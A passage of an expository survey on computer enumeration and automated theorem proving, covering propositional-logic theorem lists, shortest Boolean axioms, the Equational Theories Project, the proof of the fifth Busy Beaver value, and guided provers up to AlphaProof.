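| 7 | 38 | ¬p→(p→q), and (q→r)→((p→q)→(p→r)) |
| 9 | 89 | |
| 13 | 672 | |
| 17 | 5,221 | ¬¬p→p |
| 19 | 15,275 | p→¬¬p, and (p→(q→r))→(q→(p→r)) |
| 25 | 385,789 | |
| 29 | 3,449,251 | |

The familiar theorems in the table are among the first 23,389 entries, and nothing in the list distinguishes them from the others.

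There are about 3.8 × 10¹³ ways to write a code of 29 symbols, but the program had to try only 25,589,216 because it combined only codes it had already kept. In 10,590,026 of these the formulas did not match, and another 11,549,939 proved nothing new. Generating the candidates took under an hour, but removing special cases of more general theorems took more than 17 days, because the program had to compare theorems in pairs. Even after this pruning, the number of new theorems roughly triples with every two symbols added to the code.

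By April 2023, Discher had extended the search to 37 symbols on a machine with 1,024 gigabytes of memory at RWTH Aachen University. The file for length 37 alone holds 506,656,999 proofs. The project page, xamidi's *pmGenerator*, now lists files up to length 39, which take up 481 gigabytes. The step from 29 to 37 shortened five of the 196 proofs, because they all use an intermediate theorem that turned out to have a code of 37 symbols instead of 39.

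Most of the laws a student learns first lie far beyond this. As of April 2023, the shortest known code for the law that "P or (Q and R)" is equivalent to "(P or Q) and (P or R)" had 249 symbols. The shortest known codes for the laws that allow regrouping had 317 symbols for "and" and 1,877 for "if and only if". Each of these three laws can be checked with an eight-row truth table. If the number of new theorems kept tripling, there would be about 10⁴⁴⁷ of them at length 1,877.

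These lengths partly reflect the notation. With only → and ¬, "if and only if" becomes a long formula, and a code repeats a lemma in full every time it uses it. An earlier code for the last law had 1,883 symbols but only 222 different intermediate results, so the proof would take a couple of hundred lines if it cited lemmas by name. A search that builds complete codes in order of length does not benefit from this shorter form.

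The order also depends on the axioms. Jan Łukasiewicz gave a different set of three axioms that yields exactly the same theorems. *Principia Mathematica theorems derived from Łukasiewicz axioms* (Discher, 2025) reports that the shortest known derivation of Axiom 2 from them takes 91 steps, whereas in the list above it comes at length 1. One can also start from a single axiom. *Application for a Computing Time Project on the RWTH Compute Cluster* (Discher, 2026) prints a proof of p→p from one such axiom, and the proof's code has 65 symbols instead of five. So a theorem's early place in the list is evidence that it is basic only if there is some independent reason to prefer those axioms.

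### Wolfram's list

Ordering theorems by the size of the statement avoids that dependence. The physicist Stephen Wolfram did this for equations in "and", "or" and "not", such as "p and q = q and p". The list in his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002) runs to nearly 3,000 equations, and he marked the 14 that typical logic textbooks name. They include the laws that the order of p and q makes no difference in "p and q" or "p or q", that "not not p" is p, and that "p or not p" is always true, as well as the two distributive laws, one of which is "p and (q or r) = (p and q) or (p and r)".

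Wolfram then tried a mechanical rule that picks out an equation if it does not follow from the equations before it in the list. The rule picked 13 of the 14 named laws and nothing else. It missed the second distributive law, at position 2,814, which follows from earlier entries but only by a long proof. This is the closest agreement between a mechanical rule and human choices in any of the three projects.

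The match between the equations that Wolfram's rule picks and the laws that textbooks name is less impressive than it looks, because both are in effect sets of axioms. Students derive the other laws from the named ones. The rule picks an equation only if it adds something the earlier picks lacked, and it stops once its picks are enough to derive everything else. The match shows that textbook authors and the rule both favour short starting points without redundancy. It doesn't show which consequences of the axioms people value.

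Wolfram saw this difficulty. The rule can pick only finitely many theorems from any finite set of axioms, which is like saying that nothing about a system is interesting once one knows its rules. Wolfram also ran the rule on equations written with a single operation, Nand, where "p Nand q" means "not both p and q". It picked six equations, the last at position 539, and all the others can be derived from those six. Nand equations have no textbook tradition, so the only evidence that the rule matches human judgment here is Wolfram's opinion that its choices agree rather well with what a person might pick.

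The theorems the rule picks also depend on the order of the list. Discher's list starts with the three axioms, and everything else follows from them, so the rule would pick only the axioms and leave out even p→p.

Wolfram's remedy was to also count a theorem as interesting if its shortest proof from simpler theorems is long. This criterion adds the second distributive law and is close to what Wang had called depth. But it requires knowing the length of the shortest proof, which is often unknown even in propositional logic. Discher reported in March 2026 that the best known proofs of a set of target theorems from single axioms had 18,547 steps in total, while the highest proved lower bound was 3,913.

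Proof length also varies with the axioms. In Wolfram's *Proof lengths in logic*, an automated prover looked for short proofs of 582 equations from each of eight sets of axioms. One of the simplest laws in logic is that p Nand q equals q Nand p. Two of the sets include this law as an axiom, so its proof takes one step. From two others, the proofs the prover found took 118 and 119 steps.

### The shortest axiom for logic

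Wolfram also went through a list of possible axioms, looking for a single equation from which all of propositional logic follows. Logicians had worked on similar questions for decades. In 1913 Henry Sheffer gave a set of three Nand equations that, by Wolfram's count, uses 17 Nands, compared with 94 for a textbook set translated into Nand. Single equations were known to exist, but they were very long. *Single axioms for Boolean algebra*, a June 2000 report from Argonne National Laboratory, gave one for Nand with 105 symbols.

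Wolfram looked at equations with six Nands on the left and one letter on the right. Six Nands join seven letters, and there are 132 ways to bracket them. With three different letters to choose from, that makes 132 × 3⁷ = 288,684 candidates. The search then narrowed them down in stages:

1. Discard a candidate if some small operation table satisfies it but breaks a known law of Nand. There is, for example, a table with four values that satisfies (((b·a)·c)·a)·(a·c) = a, a shorter equation with five Nands, but in which p·q is not always equal to q·p. No axiom for logic can allow such a table.
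2. Tables with up to three values left 296 candidates, and tables with up to four values left 100.
3. Removing mirror images and copies with renamed letters left 25.
4. An automated prover, Waldmeister, derived the known axioms of logic from two of the 25.

One of the two, in which the dot stands for Nand, is

((p·q)·r)·(p·((p·r)·p)) = r.

Anyone can check that the equation is true of Nand. If r is true, the left half has the same value as "p and q" and the right half has the same value as "not p", so they are never both true and their Nand is true. If r is false, both halves are true, so their Nand is false. Either way the result is r. It is harder to prove that every other law follows from this equation. The prover took 307 steps to do so, and Wolfram (2025) says in *Who Can Understand the Proof?* that nobody has understood them.

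The proof uses only a small part of such a list. To prove just that p·q equals q·p, the prover combined the axiom with itself and then combined the results. At the second round, the main way of combining equations yields 31,431 new ones, of which the proof uses 13. A simpler way yields 5,062, none of which the proof uses. Although the prover chose which equations to pursue, it still held just over a million in reserve at its peak.

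William McCune and colleagues at Argonne were working on the same problem, and Wolfram sent them the 25 candidates. In June 2000, Veroff and McCune proved in *A Short Sheffer axiom for Boolean algebra* that one of them is enough on its own to axiomatize Boolean algebra. It has 15 symbols, including the equals sign, while the shortest they had known before had 105. *Short single axioms for boolean algebra* (2002), by McCune, Veroff and colleagues, showed that no shorter Nand axiom exists. In *A single axiom for Boolean algebra*, a discussion that Burris (2025) opened, Bruno Le Floch thought there was a good chance that Wolfram had found both axioms first, although McCune's group published first.

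Enumeration suited the two searches because showing that an axiom is the shortest possible requires ruling out every shorter one, and there are finitely many of those. Wang had suggested a method of this kind in 1960, generating proofs and tables side by side until one of them settles the case, which may never happen. Wolfram's notes on the search list 19 of the 25 candidates as having neither a proof nor a table that rules them out, though by Le Floch's account Wolfram later wrote that only the two proved axioms work.

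Occasionally the list of theorems derivable from a candidate axiom is finite, which shows that the axiom is too weak. Walsh and Fitelson had looked for the shortest single axioms for propositional logic in terms of → and ¬, and one candidate was still undecided. According to the *pmGenerator* page, the program derived nine further theorems from it and then could derive no more, so it cannot be a single axiom for propositional logic.

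But the question did not come from enumeration. Wolfram notes that anyone who went through the simplest few thousand sets of axioms would quite likely come across one for logic. The list itself would not show which one it was. Wolfram suspects that only history distinguishes the axioms of logic from the rest, and concludes that history is also the only real reason mathematicians use their other axiom systems. One could reply that logic matters because people reason with it, but a program that compares axioms by size does not take that into account.

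### Why little of this carries over to ZFC

Each of these projects relied on a way to reject statements. Wang's program had a decision method, and Wolfram could rule out candidates with small tables. ZFC has no decision method, so a program that forms and tests statements would have to leave some undecided forever. Wolfram's rule has a further problem because it requires knowing that an equation does *not* follow from the earlier ones. Wang pointed out that Samuel Linial and Emil Post had proved that no general method settles such questions, even for sets of propositional axioms.

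Suppose someone could nevertheless apply Wolfram's rule to the theorems of ZFC, in order of size. Richard Montague proved that if ZFC is consistent, no finite number of its theorems is enough to derive the rest, so the rule would never stop picking. But the statements it picked would be ones that supply more axioms. The theorem that there are infinitely many primes needs only a few basic axioms about sets, and these are probably shorter than the theorem itself when "prime" is written out in the language of sets. The rule would then pass over it, and over nearly everything else that number theorists have proved. The theorems prized in number theory are consequences of the axioms, unlike the named laws of propositional logic, which are starting points.

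The test of a short statement with only long proofs looks more promising, since it at least applies to consequences. In propositional logic, the size of a statement limits the length of its shortest proof, because one can always write out the truth table. ZFC has no such limit that a program can calculate, so a short statement that has not yet appeared on the list may be deep, or may have no proof at all. One can still compare the known proofs of existing theorems. Wang noted that this only applies to past results, and that a mechanical test for what will matter later is much harder to find.

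One of Wang's results gives some support to the other side. His third program dealt with the next five chapters of *Principia*, which add "for all" and "there is", and an improved version proved all 158 theorems in about four minutes. That logic has no general decision method, but to Wang's surprise, all the theorems fell within a simple part of it that does have one. The program proved one theorem using propositional logic alone, where Whitehead and Russell had used laws about "for all". So the theorems people write down can be much easier than the worst case. This is weak evidence about ZFC, because those chapters collect the elementary laws of the subject, which nobody chose for being hard.

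## Projects that settled every question in a finite family

Wang's first program could settle every statement it wrote down because propositional logic has a decision method. Most of mathematics has none, so a program may get stuck on any question it writes down there. Two recent projects each started with a finite list of questions, of a kind that no general method can answer, and settled them all.

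### 4,694 laws

The mathematician Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project, which concerns magmas, in September 2024. A magma is a set with an operation ◇ that combines any two members into a member of the set, with no further conditions. The whole numbers with addition form a magma, and so do the two truth values with Nand. A law is an equation that holds whatever members replace its letters. The commutative law x◇y = y◇x, for example, holds for addition but not for subtraction.

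A magma is a set with a binary operation, written ◇, and one law implies another if every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) covers all 4,694 laws with at most four uses of ◇, not counting copies with the letters renamed or the sides exchanged. There are 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions of whether one of these laws implies another. The idea came from a 2023 MathOverflow question about whether any law lies between the associative law and the law that all products are equal.

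As with the list of ZFC's theorems, a search eventually finds a proof of every true implication, because finitely many substitutions allowed by the first law turn one side of the second law into the other. Showing that an implication is false requires a magma that obeys the first law and breaks the second. That magma may have to be infinite, and no systematic search is sure to find it.

For a true implication, take law 999 in the project's numbering, x = y◇((z◇w)◇(y◇x)). It implies law 86, x = y◇(z◇(y◇x)), which has a single letter where law 999 has the product z◇w:

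1. The right-hand side of law 999 is a product, so every member of the magma is a product of two members.
2. For any member u, one can therefore choose z and w so that z◇w = u.
3. With that choice, law 999 becomes x = y◇(u◇(y◇x)), for any x, y and u. This is law 86.

The automated prover Vampire found this argument, and a script turned its output into a Lean proof.

One false implication is from law 1648, x = (x◇y)◇((x◇y)◇y), to law 206, x = (x◇(x◇y))◇y. A counterexample uses the integers, where x◇x is x and, if x and y differ, x◇y is x moved one step away from y. So 5◇9 is 4, and 5◇2 is 6. If y is greater than x, then x◇y is x−1, (x−1)◇y is x−2, and (x−1)◇(x−2) is x, as law 1648 requires. The case where y is smaller is symmetric. But law 206 fails for x = 0 and y = 1, because 0◇1 is −1, 0◇(−1) is 1, and 1◇1 is 1 rather than 0.

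Every finite magma that satisfies law 1648 also satisfies law 206. Law 1648 determines x from x◇y and y, so for a fixed y, different x's give different products x◇y. In a finite magma, every element z therefore equals x◇y for some x. Law 1648 then becomes x = z◇(z◇y), and multiplying both sides by y on the right gives z = (z◇(z◇y))◇y, which is law 206.

### Which methods settled the implications

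If one includes the question of whether each law implies itself, 8,178,279 implications are true and 13,855,357 are false.

Most of the true implications are trivial. Of the 4,694 laws, 1,496 are equivalent to x = y, which holds only in a magma with one element. Any law with x alone on one side and no x on the other is equivalent to x = y, since the other side stays the same whatever x is. Every law holds in a one-element magma, so each of these 1,496 laws implies all 4,694. That makes 7,022,224 implications, or about 86% of the true ones.

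Much of the rest follows by chaining: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Reversing the order of every product in two laws also preserves any implication between them. With these two shortcuts, only 10,657 implications needed a separate proof. Simple rewriting, which applies one law to parts of another, produced about 15,000 implications by brute force, and chaining them produced about four million more. Automated provers could handle all the true implications without help. According to Bolan and colleagues, the prover Prover9, on its default settings, derives all the consequences of a given law within a second, except for two laws and their mirror images, which take somewhat longer.

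To refute the false implications, contributors tested every magma with two, three or four members, about 4.3 billion multiplication tables, in 165 hours of processor time. Just 524 of these tables refuted 13,632,566 implications, leaving about 223,000 false ones. The roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ tables with five members were too many to try, and random sampling helped little because a random table obeys few laws.

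Contributors searched families of magmas that were likely to obey more laws. One family uses the remainders on division by a prime, with x◇y = ax + by for fixed a and b. For example, take the prime 11 and x◇y = x + 7y. The right-hand side of the law x = y◇(((x◇y)◇x)◇y) is then 56x + 99y, which equals x because 56 leaves remainder 1 and 99 leaves remainder 0. But x◇x is 8x, so the law x = x◇x fails.

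Many of the remaining implications could be refuted only with infinite magmas, which contributors often built with a greedy construction. One starts with a few entries that break the unwanted law and fills in the infinite table one entry at a time, following rules that guarantee the next entry can always be added without contradiction. Suppose the table must obey law 73, x = y◇(y◇(x◇y)). If x◇y and z◇y were both w for different x and z, then y◇(y◇w) would have to equal both x and z. So one adds the rule that no two entries in a column are equal, and looks for the next conflict. Automated provers helped to test proposed rules, but people had to think of some of them. People also often overlooked cases, and checks with the provers and Lean revealed gaps that sometimes required major revisions.

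About two dozen false implications needed constructions of their own. The hardest to disprove was that law 1729, x = (y◇y)◇((y◇x)◇y), implies law 817. Several contributors worked on it for months. They built the counterexample by choosing its squares (members of the form y◇y) first, then the products of squares with other members, and then everything else. The Lean proof takes just over 4,000 lines. The project finished on 14 April 2025, with contributions from more than fifty people.

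Contributors formalised 10,657 true implications and 586,925 false ones in Lean, and ordinary programs outside Lean derived the rest of the 22 million answers by chaining implications and taking mirror images.

The contributors also asked the same questions about finite magmas only, where another 820 implications hold. When the paper appeared in December 2025, the only question still open, apart from its mirror image, was whether law 677 implies law 255 for finite magmas. Contributors had obtained false proofs that it does because they misplaced a "for all" when they wrote the problem out for Prover9, which correctly proved a different statement.

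### What mathematicians kept

Bolan and colleagues single out, among other things, the class of magmas that obey law 1485, which they call weak central groupoids. Donald Knuth and others had studied a narrower class, whose finite examples always have a square number of members. Every finite weak central groupoid the project found has n² or 2n² members, but nobody in the project could prove that this always holds. Showing that law 1485 does not imply the law x = (x◇x)◇(x◇x) also took a special technique, and the project's other methods did not seem to work easily.

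Another is a way to build new magmas from old ones by adding a correction term to the operation. It resembles cohomology, an established tool in group theory, and the paper suggests developing it further. *The Latent Space of Equational Theories* (2026) says the exhaustive approach made largely unexplored laws suddenly look meaningful. Its example is the Asterix and Obelix laws, the first of which implies the second in finite magmas but not in infinite ones. *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026) studies semigroups, which are magmas that obey the associative law, and reuses the project's tools for turning Vampire proofs into Lean.

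People mostly took away techniques and a few odd structures, and hardly any of the 22 million individual answers. The numbering doesn't help to find the important laws either. The associative law, for example, which much of algebra assumes, is number 4,512.

### The fifth Busy Beaver number

The other project concerned Turing machines. The machines in question work on an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step the machine reads one cell, looks up its current state in a table, writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right and changes state. This table has five states:

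| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, state B | write 1, go left, state C |
| B | write 1, go right, state C | write 1, go right, state B |
| C | write 1, go right, state D | write 0, go left, state E |
| D | write 1, go left, state A | write 1, go left, state D |
| E | halt | write 0, go left, state A |

The machine starts in state A on a tape of zeros, writes four 1s in four steps, and turns back. It keeps moving back and forth and halts after 47,176,870 steps.

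The Busy Beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state, two-symbol Turing machine can take before halting when started on a tape of zeros. Tibor Radó introduced these numbers in 1962 as a simple example of something no program can compute for every n. Anyone who could compute S(n) could tell whether such a machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never halt.

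One can still find S(n) for a particular n. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine in the table, and nobody found another that ran longer before halting. To prove that S(5) is 47,176,870, one has to show that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5).

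In 2022 Tristan Stérin set up the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration to find the fifth Busy Beaver value. Most of its contributors have no academic post, and several are anonymous. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting proof.

A five-state table has ten entries. Each is one of 20 instructions or a halt, which makes 21¹⁰, or about 16.7 trillion, tables. The proof avoids most of them by filling in a table only as the machine needs it:

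1. Start with an empty table and run the machine until it reaches an entry that is missing.
2. Make a copy of the table for each way of filling in that entry, and run each copy in turn. States that the machine has not yet used are interchangeable, so only one of them needs a copy.
3. If one can prove that a machine runs for ever, make no copies of it. It will never reach its missing entries, so they make no difference.

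This leaves 181,385,789 machines. The third step requires knowing which machines run forever, so nobody could have known the exact count before the proof was complete.

### Deciders

The Challenge ran each machine through a series of programs called deciders, each of which returns "halts", "never halts" or "unknown", until one gave a definite answer.

The simplest decider searches for a loop, where the machine returns to an earlier situation, either exactly or shifted along the tape. Most of the others search for a closed set of situations, where a situation consists of the tape, the machine's position on it and its state. The set contains the starting situation, each step from a situation in the set leads to another one in it, and the machine does not halt in any of them, so it never halts. For example, if a machine in state A reads 0, writes 1, moves right and stays in state A, the set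 can be all situations in which the machine is in state A and there are only zeros at its position and to the right. The set may include situations that the machine never reaches, which often makes it much easier to describe than the machine's actual history.

| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Looking for loops (includes machines that halt during the search) | 175,373,810 |
| Closed sets that track short stretches of tape | 6,005,142 |
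| Closed sets that track repeated blocks of symbols | 6,577 |
| Closed sets given by a finite automaton, a simple device that reads the tape symbol by symbol | 40 |
| Running the machine until it halts | 183 |
| Showing that the machine soon behaves like one already settled | 24 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, had already picked out the 13 machines in the last row in 2003, most of them as unsolved. Five of them keep three numbers on the tape in a fixed relation, and would halt if the relation ever broke. Another five run two binary counters that have to avoid overflowing at the wrong moment. The other three machines each behave differently:

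- Skelet #1 does end up in a loop, but only after about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps, and each round of the loop takes 8,468,569,863 steps.
- Skelet #10 counts in Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, each the sum of the two before). It writes 17 as 13 + 3 + 1. It keeps two such counters and would halt if they got out of step.
- Skelet #17 transforms a list of numbers, and halts only if the first two are 0 and the rest are even. It was the last to fall, and its formal proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

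Maja Kądziołka, with Jason Yuen, wrote formal proofs for all of these except Skelet #17. In the spring of 2024 an anonymous contributor called mxdys released a complete proof in Coq (now Rocq). It runs the whole enumeration inside the proof assistant, which surprised other contributors and means that no outside program could have missed a machine. Coq checks the proof in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Anyone who trusts Coq needs to read only the 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions.

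### Why six states is harder

The six-state case has about 33 billion machines to consider. By September 2025, deciders and about 2,000 individual proofs had settled all but about 1,214 of them. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin, reported another large reduction in February 2026.

More of the same work is unlikely to settle Antihydra, one of the open machines. Its behaviour depends on a sequence that starts at 8, in which each term n is followed by 3n/2 if n is even and (3n − 1)/2 if n is odd. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point in the sequence, there have been more than twice as many odd terms as even ones.

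If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, Antihydra becomes less and less likely to halt as the sequence goes on. Blanchard and colleagues report a heuristic estimate that its chance of ever halting is less than one in 10^224,000,000. This is not a proof, and the question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a similar rule that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades. Blanchard's group has found about a dozen other six-state machines like Antihydra, and predicts that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). Brady made a similar prediction about S(5), which was proved wrong after 34 years.

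The other difficulty is how long six-state machines can run. Every five-state machine that halts does so within about 47 million steps, so a computer can run it to the end. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that one contributor raised the lower bound on the sixth number in June 2025 and raised it again nine days later. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* credits the record to mxdys, and it still stood in July 2026. The bound is S(6) > 2↑↑↑5, a tower of twos whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. In the notation of Boolos's inference, that is f(4, 5). One of the open machines could halt even later, and nobody could find out by running it.

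### Machines that ZFC cannot settle

ZFC may be able to settle whether Antihydra halts, but it cannot prove the value of S(n) for large enough n. Consider the machine from the first section that goes through every possible proof in ZF and halts if it finds one of 0 = 1, and let n be its number of states. Assume that ZF is consistent and proves no false statements about machines. If ZF proved that S(n) equals some number b, it could also prove that the machine does not halt in its first b steps, by checking each step. ZF would then have proved that the machine never halts, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. So ZF cannot prove the value of S(n). Neither can ZFC, because adding the axiom of choice does not change which machines can be proved to run forever.

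The first explicit bound on how small n can be came from a machine that Yedidia and Aaronson built in 2016. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) gives it 7,910 states, while Pascal Michel's survey, *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009, since updated), gives it 7,918. Yedidia and Aaronson thought that a machine searching directly through ZFC's theorems would need a huge number of states, because all the axioms and rules of inference would have to be programmed. They used a statement of Friedman's about graphs instead, so their result relied on a theorem of Friedman's with no published proof and on the consistency of a system stronger than ZFC.

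They were too pessimistic about the direct search. Within the same month Stefan O'Rear had a machine that searches ZF for a contradiction with 1,919 states, and then one with 748. Others have gone on shrinking it, as BusyBeaverWiki records:

| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade |
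| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The last three have formal proofs in Rocq, which their authors or collaborators wrote with AI models. The value of S(5) can be proved in ZF, so the smallest n for which ZF cannot prove the value of S(n) is at least 6. It is at most 215, and Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20. Stronger systems also cannot settle whether certain machines halt. In February 2026 Matthew House published a 493-state example for ZFC plus an axiom about very large infinite sets.

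Aaronson, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, argues that the number of states is a real measure of complexity for a machine that starts on a tape of zeros, because the machine has nowhere else to put its complexity. Tiny machines that can simulate any other machine exist, but they need a long description of that machine on the tape. By this measure, the listing procedure is very simple. A machine with 215 states can go through every proof in ZF, and its table has 430 entries and takes about 500 bytes to write down. Nearly all the difficulty of mathematics must therefore lie in something other than producing correct statements.

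### Who chose the questions

These two successes do not show that a typical family of questions is within reach, because people chose both families for particular reasons. Tao's group picked the magma laws partly because they suited a large collaboration with computer help. Radó wanted a simple function that no program can compute, and the Challenge took the smallest case still open. Adding one state to that case brings in Antihydra, a machine that nobody has proved either halts or runs forever.

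Only 13 of 181 million machines and about two dozen of 22 million implications needed individual attention, but those few took a large part of the human effort. People also came up with the methods that settled the rest, such as using closed sets or remainders modulo a prime. General-purpose AI models did little in either project. Blanchard and colleagues write that no AI code completion went into the Coq proof and that AI had limited success in the Equational Theories Project. Both projects finished before the AI results of 2026, so they are weak evidence about how much of this work could be automated now.

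Settling every question in a family can show that something does not exist, or which example is the smallest, as Wolfram's search for the shortest axiom did. Of the 4,694 laws, each one that allows more than one member has an example with two to five members, except for one law and its mirror image, whose smallest such example has seven. Few people wanted that fact for its own sake, and the same is probably true of the exact value of S(5).

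Antihydra is a better argument for enumeration. A list of machines led to the question of whether odd numbers in that sequence could ever outnumber even ones two to one, which nobody had set out to ask. It stood out because the deciders failed on it. Mathematicians now want to know the answer, while almost nothing in Wang's or Discher's lists has drawn such interest. Still, the deciders failed for a time on thousands of machines, and people singled this one out after working out what it did and noticing that it resembled the Collatz problem.

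## What replaced enumeration: guided search, and the AI proofs of 2026

Trying every case worked for the magma laws and the five-state machines because each family was finite and most of its members were easy. Enumeration is of little use for proving one particular statement. Since 1956, many provers have instead started from the statement and chosen what to try next, and much of the progress since then has come from improving that choice.

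### The Logic Theorist

Newell and Simon (1956), in *The Logic Theory Machine*, described a program for proving theorems of *Principia Mathematica*, which they developed with Cliff Shaw. People ran it before a computer did. *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes Simon's recollection of an evening in January 1956 when his wife, three children and some graduate students each held a card with the instructions for one part of the program, or with part of its memory, such as the axioms. The group proved the theorems they were given by following their cards whenever another part of the program called on them.

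The axioms of *Principia* include (p∨p)→p and p→(q∨p), where ∨ means "or". The Logic Theorist had three main ways to attack a goal:

- Substitution: find an axiom or earlier theorem that turns into the goal when one replaces its letters.
- Detachment: to prove B, find a known theorem A→B and make A the new goal.
- Chaining: to prove A→C, find a known theorem A→B and make B→C the new goal. One can also start from a known B→C and make A→B the new goal.

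Chaining gives a quick proof of p→p. The second axiom, with p substituted for q, is p→(p∨p), so it remains to prove (p∨p)→p, which is the first axiom. *Principia* proves p→p in essentially this way.

The British Museum algorithm combined known theorems in every possible way, regardless of the target. The Logic Theorist tried only known theorems that fitted the current goal, and it skipped those whose form differed too much from it. About half of its 38 proofs took under a minute each. Being selective made it faster, but it could miss proofs of theorems that the listing procedure would eventually reach. When it failed, that meant only that it had run out of methods to try.

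### Resolution

In 1965 John Alan Robinson published resolution, a rule that combined goal-directed search with a guarantee of finding a proof if one exists. To prove a statement, one writes down the known facts and the statement's negation, then looks for a contradiction. Each line is a clause, meaning one or more simple claims joined by "or". If one clause contains a claim and another contains its negation, one may drop both and join what is left into a new clause. As in Meredith's condensed detachment, the rule uses the least specific substitution that makes the two claims match.

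Euclid's theorem that for every number there is a larger prime is a short example. Let f(n) be 1 × 2 × … × n + 1, and let d(n) be a prime that divides f(n). Dividing f(n) by any number from 2 to n leaves remainder 1, so d(n) must be greater than n.

| Line | Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d(n) is prime | Fact |
| 2 | d(n) divides f(n) | Fact |
| 3 | x is not prime, or x does not divide f(n), or x > n | Fact |
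| 4 | x is not prime, or x is not greater than a | Negation of the theorem: some number a has no prime above it |
| 5 | x is not prime, or x does not divide f(a) | Lines 3 and 4, with a for n |
| 6 | d(a) does not divide f(a) | Lines 1 and 5, with d(a) for x |
| 7 | (empty) | Lines 2 and 6 |

Line 7 has no claims left, so lines 1 to 4 contradict each other, and the theorem follows from the three facts.

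Robinson proved that whenever a set of clauses is contradictory, some series of such steps reaches the empty clause. But the rule does not determine which steps to take. Lines 1 to 4 already allow four different first steps, and each result makes more steps possible. In the same year, Larry Wos and colleagues proposed a strategy that requires every step to use the negated theorem or a clause derived from it, which leaves two of the four first steps. Every provable theorem remains provable under this strategy, as long as the facts are consistent with each other.

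In this example a person has done the cleverest part, thinking of f(n). A prover that started from the basic axioms of arithmetic would have to come up with f(n) itself, just as the provers that tackled Boolos's inference would have had to come up with the inductive sets.

### The Robbins problem

Resolution and its relatives for equations settled an open question in 1996. Edward Huntington had shown in 1933 that the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", follow from three equations. Two of them say that order and grouping make no difference to +, which plays the part of "or". The third, with n for "not", is

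n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

Soon afterwards Herbert Robbins asked whether a slightly shorter equation could replace the third:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

The new equation is true in logic, because "(x or y) and (x or not y)" amounts to x, but nobody could determine whether Huntington's equation follows from it. Alfred Tarski worked on the problem and passed it on to students and colleagues. Steve Winker later reduced it to finding two expressions C and D for which C + D = C, or even just n(C + D) = n(C).

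In October 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, reached that target after about eight days. McCune had built the two easy laws for + into the matching, so EQP did not have to process rearrangements separately. EQP also discarded equations above a set size. The proof was short enough for people to check and later to rewrite in a more readable form.

EQP guided its search crudely, mostly by preferring short equations. This suited a problem about equations with few symbols, but it would not help much with a theorem whose proof goes through long formulas or needs a new definition. For decades, provers of this kind were strongest in areas close to logic and algebra.

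### Why a trained guide makes such a difference

A rule of thumb such as "prefer short equations" treats every problem alike. A trained model can rate possible steps by their resemblance to steps that worked in other proofs, and even a moderate improvement at each step has a large effect. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps and a program that makes one attempt after another picks the right step with probability p each time. On average it needs (1/p)³⁰ attempts:

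| Chance of the right step | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁹⁰ |
| 1 in 2 | About 1 billion |
| 9 in 10 | About 24 |

This is a simplification, because most theorems have more than one proof and a good search keeps the promising part of a failed attempt. But it shows how a better guide can make a hopeless search easy without changing the number of possible proofs. This would be possible even if P ≠ NP, because a guide that learns from mathematicians' proofs needs to do well only on the kind of statement mathematicians write down.

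### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof applied this idea to Lean. DeepMind announced the results in July 2024 and published the full account in *Nature* in November 2025. By then newer systems had overtaken it, but it is the clearest example of a trained network, a tree search and a proof checker working together.

In Lean, people usually write proofs as a series of tactics, which are commands that change the current goal. For example, "induction on n" replaces a goal about every whole number n with two goals, one for n = 0 and one for the step from n to n + 1. AlphaProof's network, with about three billion parameters, took the current goals as input, suggested tactics, and estimated how many more steps the proof would need.

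The tree search used both outputs. It ran some of the suggested tactics in Lean, which rejected any that did not apply and returned the goals that the others led to. The search then put most of its effort into the branches with the best estimates. When a tactic split a goal into several, a proof had to deal with all of them, so the search scored the split by its hardest goal.

The network first trained on a large body of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written for Mathlib. For the main stage, DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical prose into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one and trained on its successes. Mistranslations did little harm at this stage, because AlphaProof could still practise on a statement that differed from the original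 problem.

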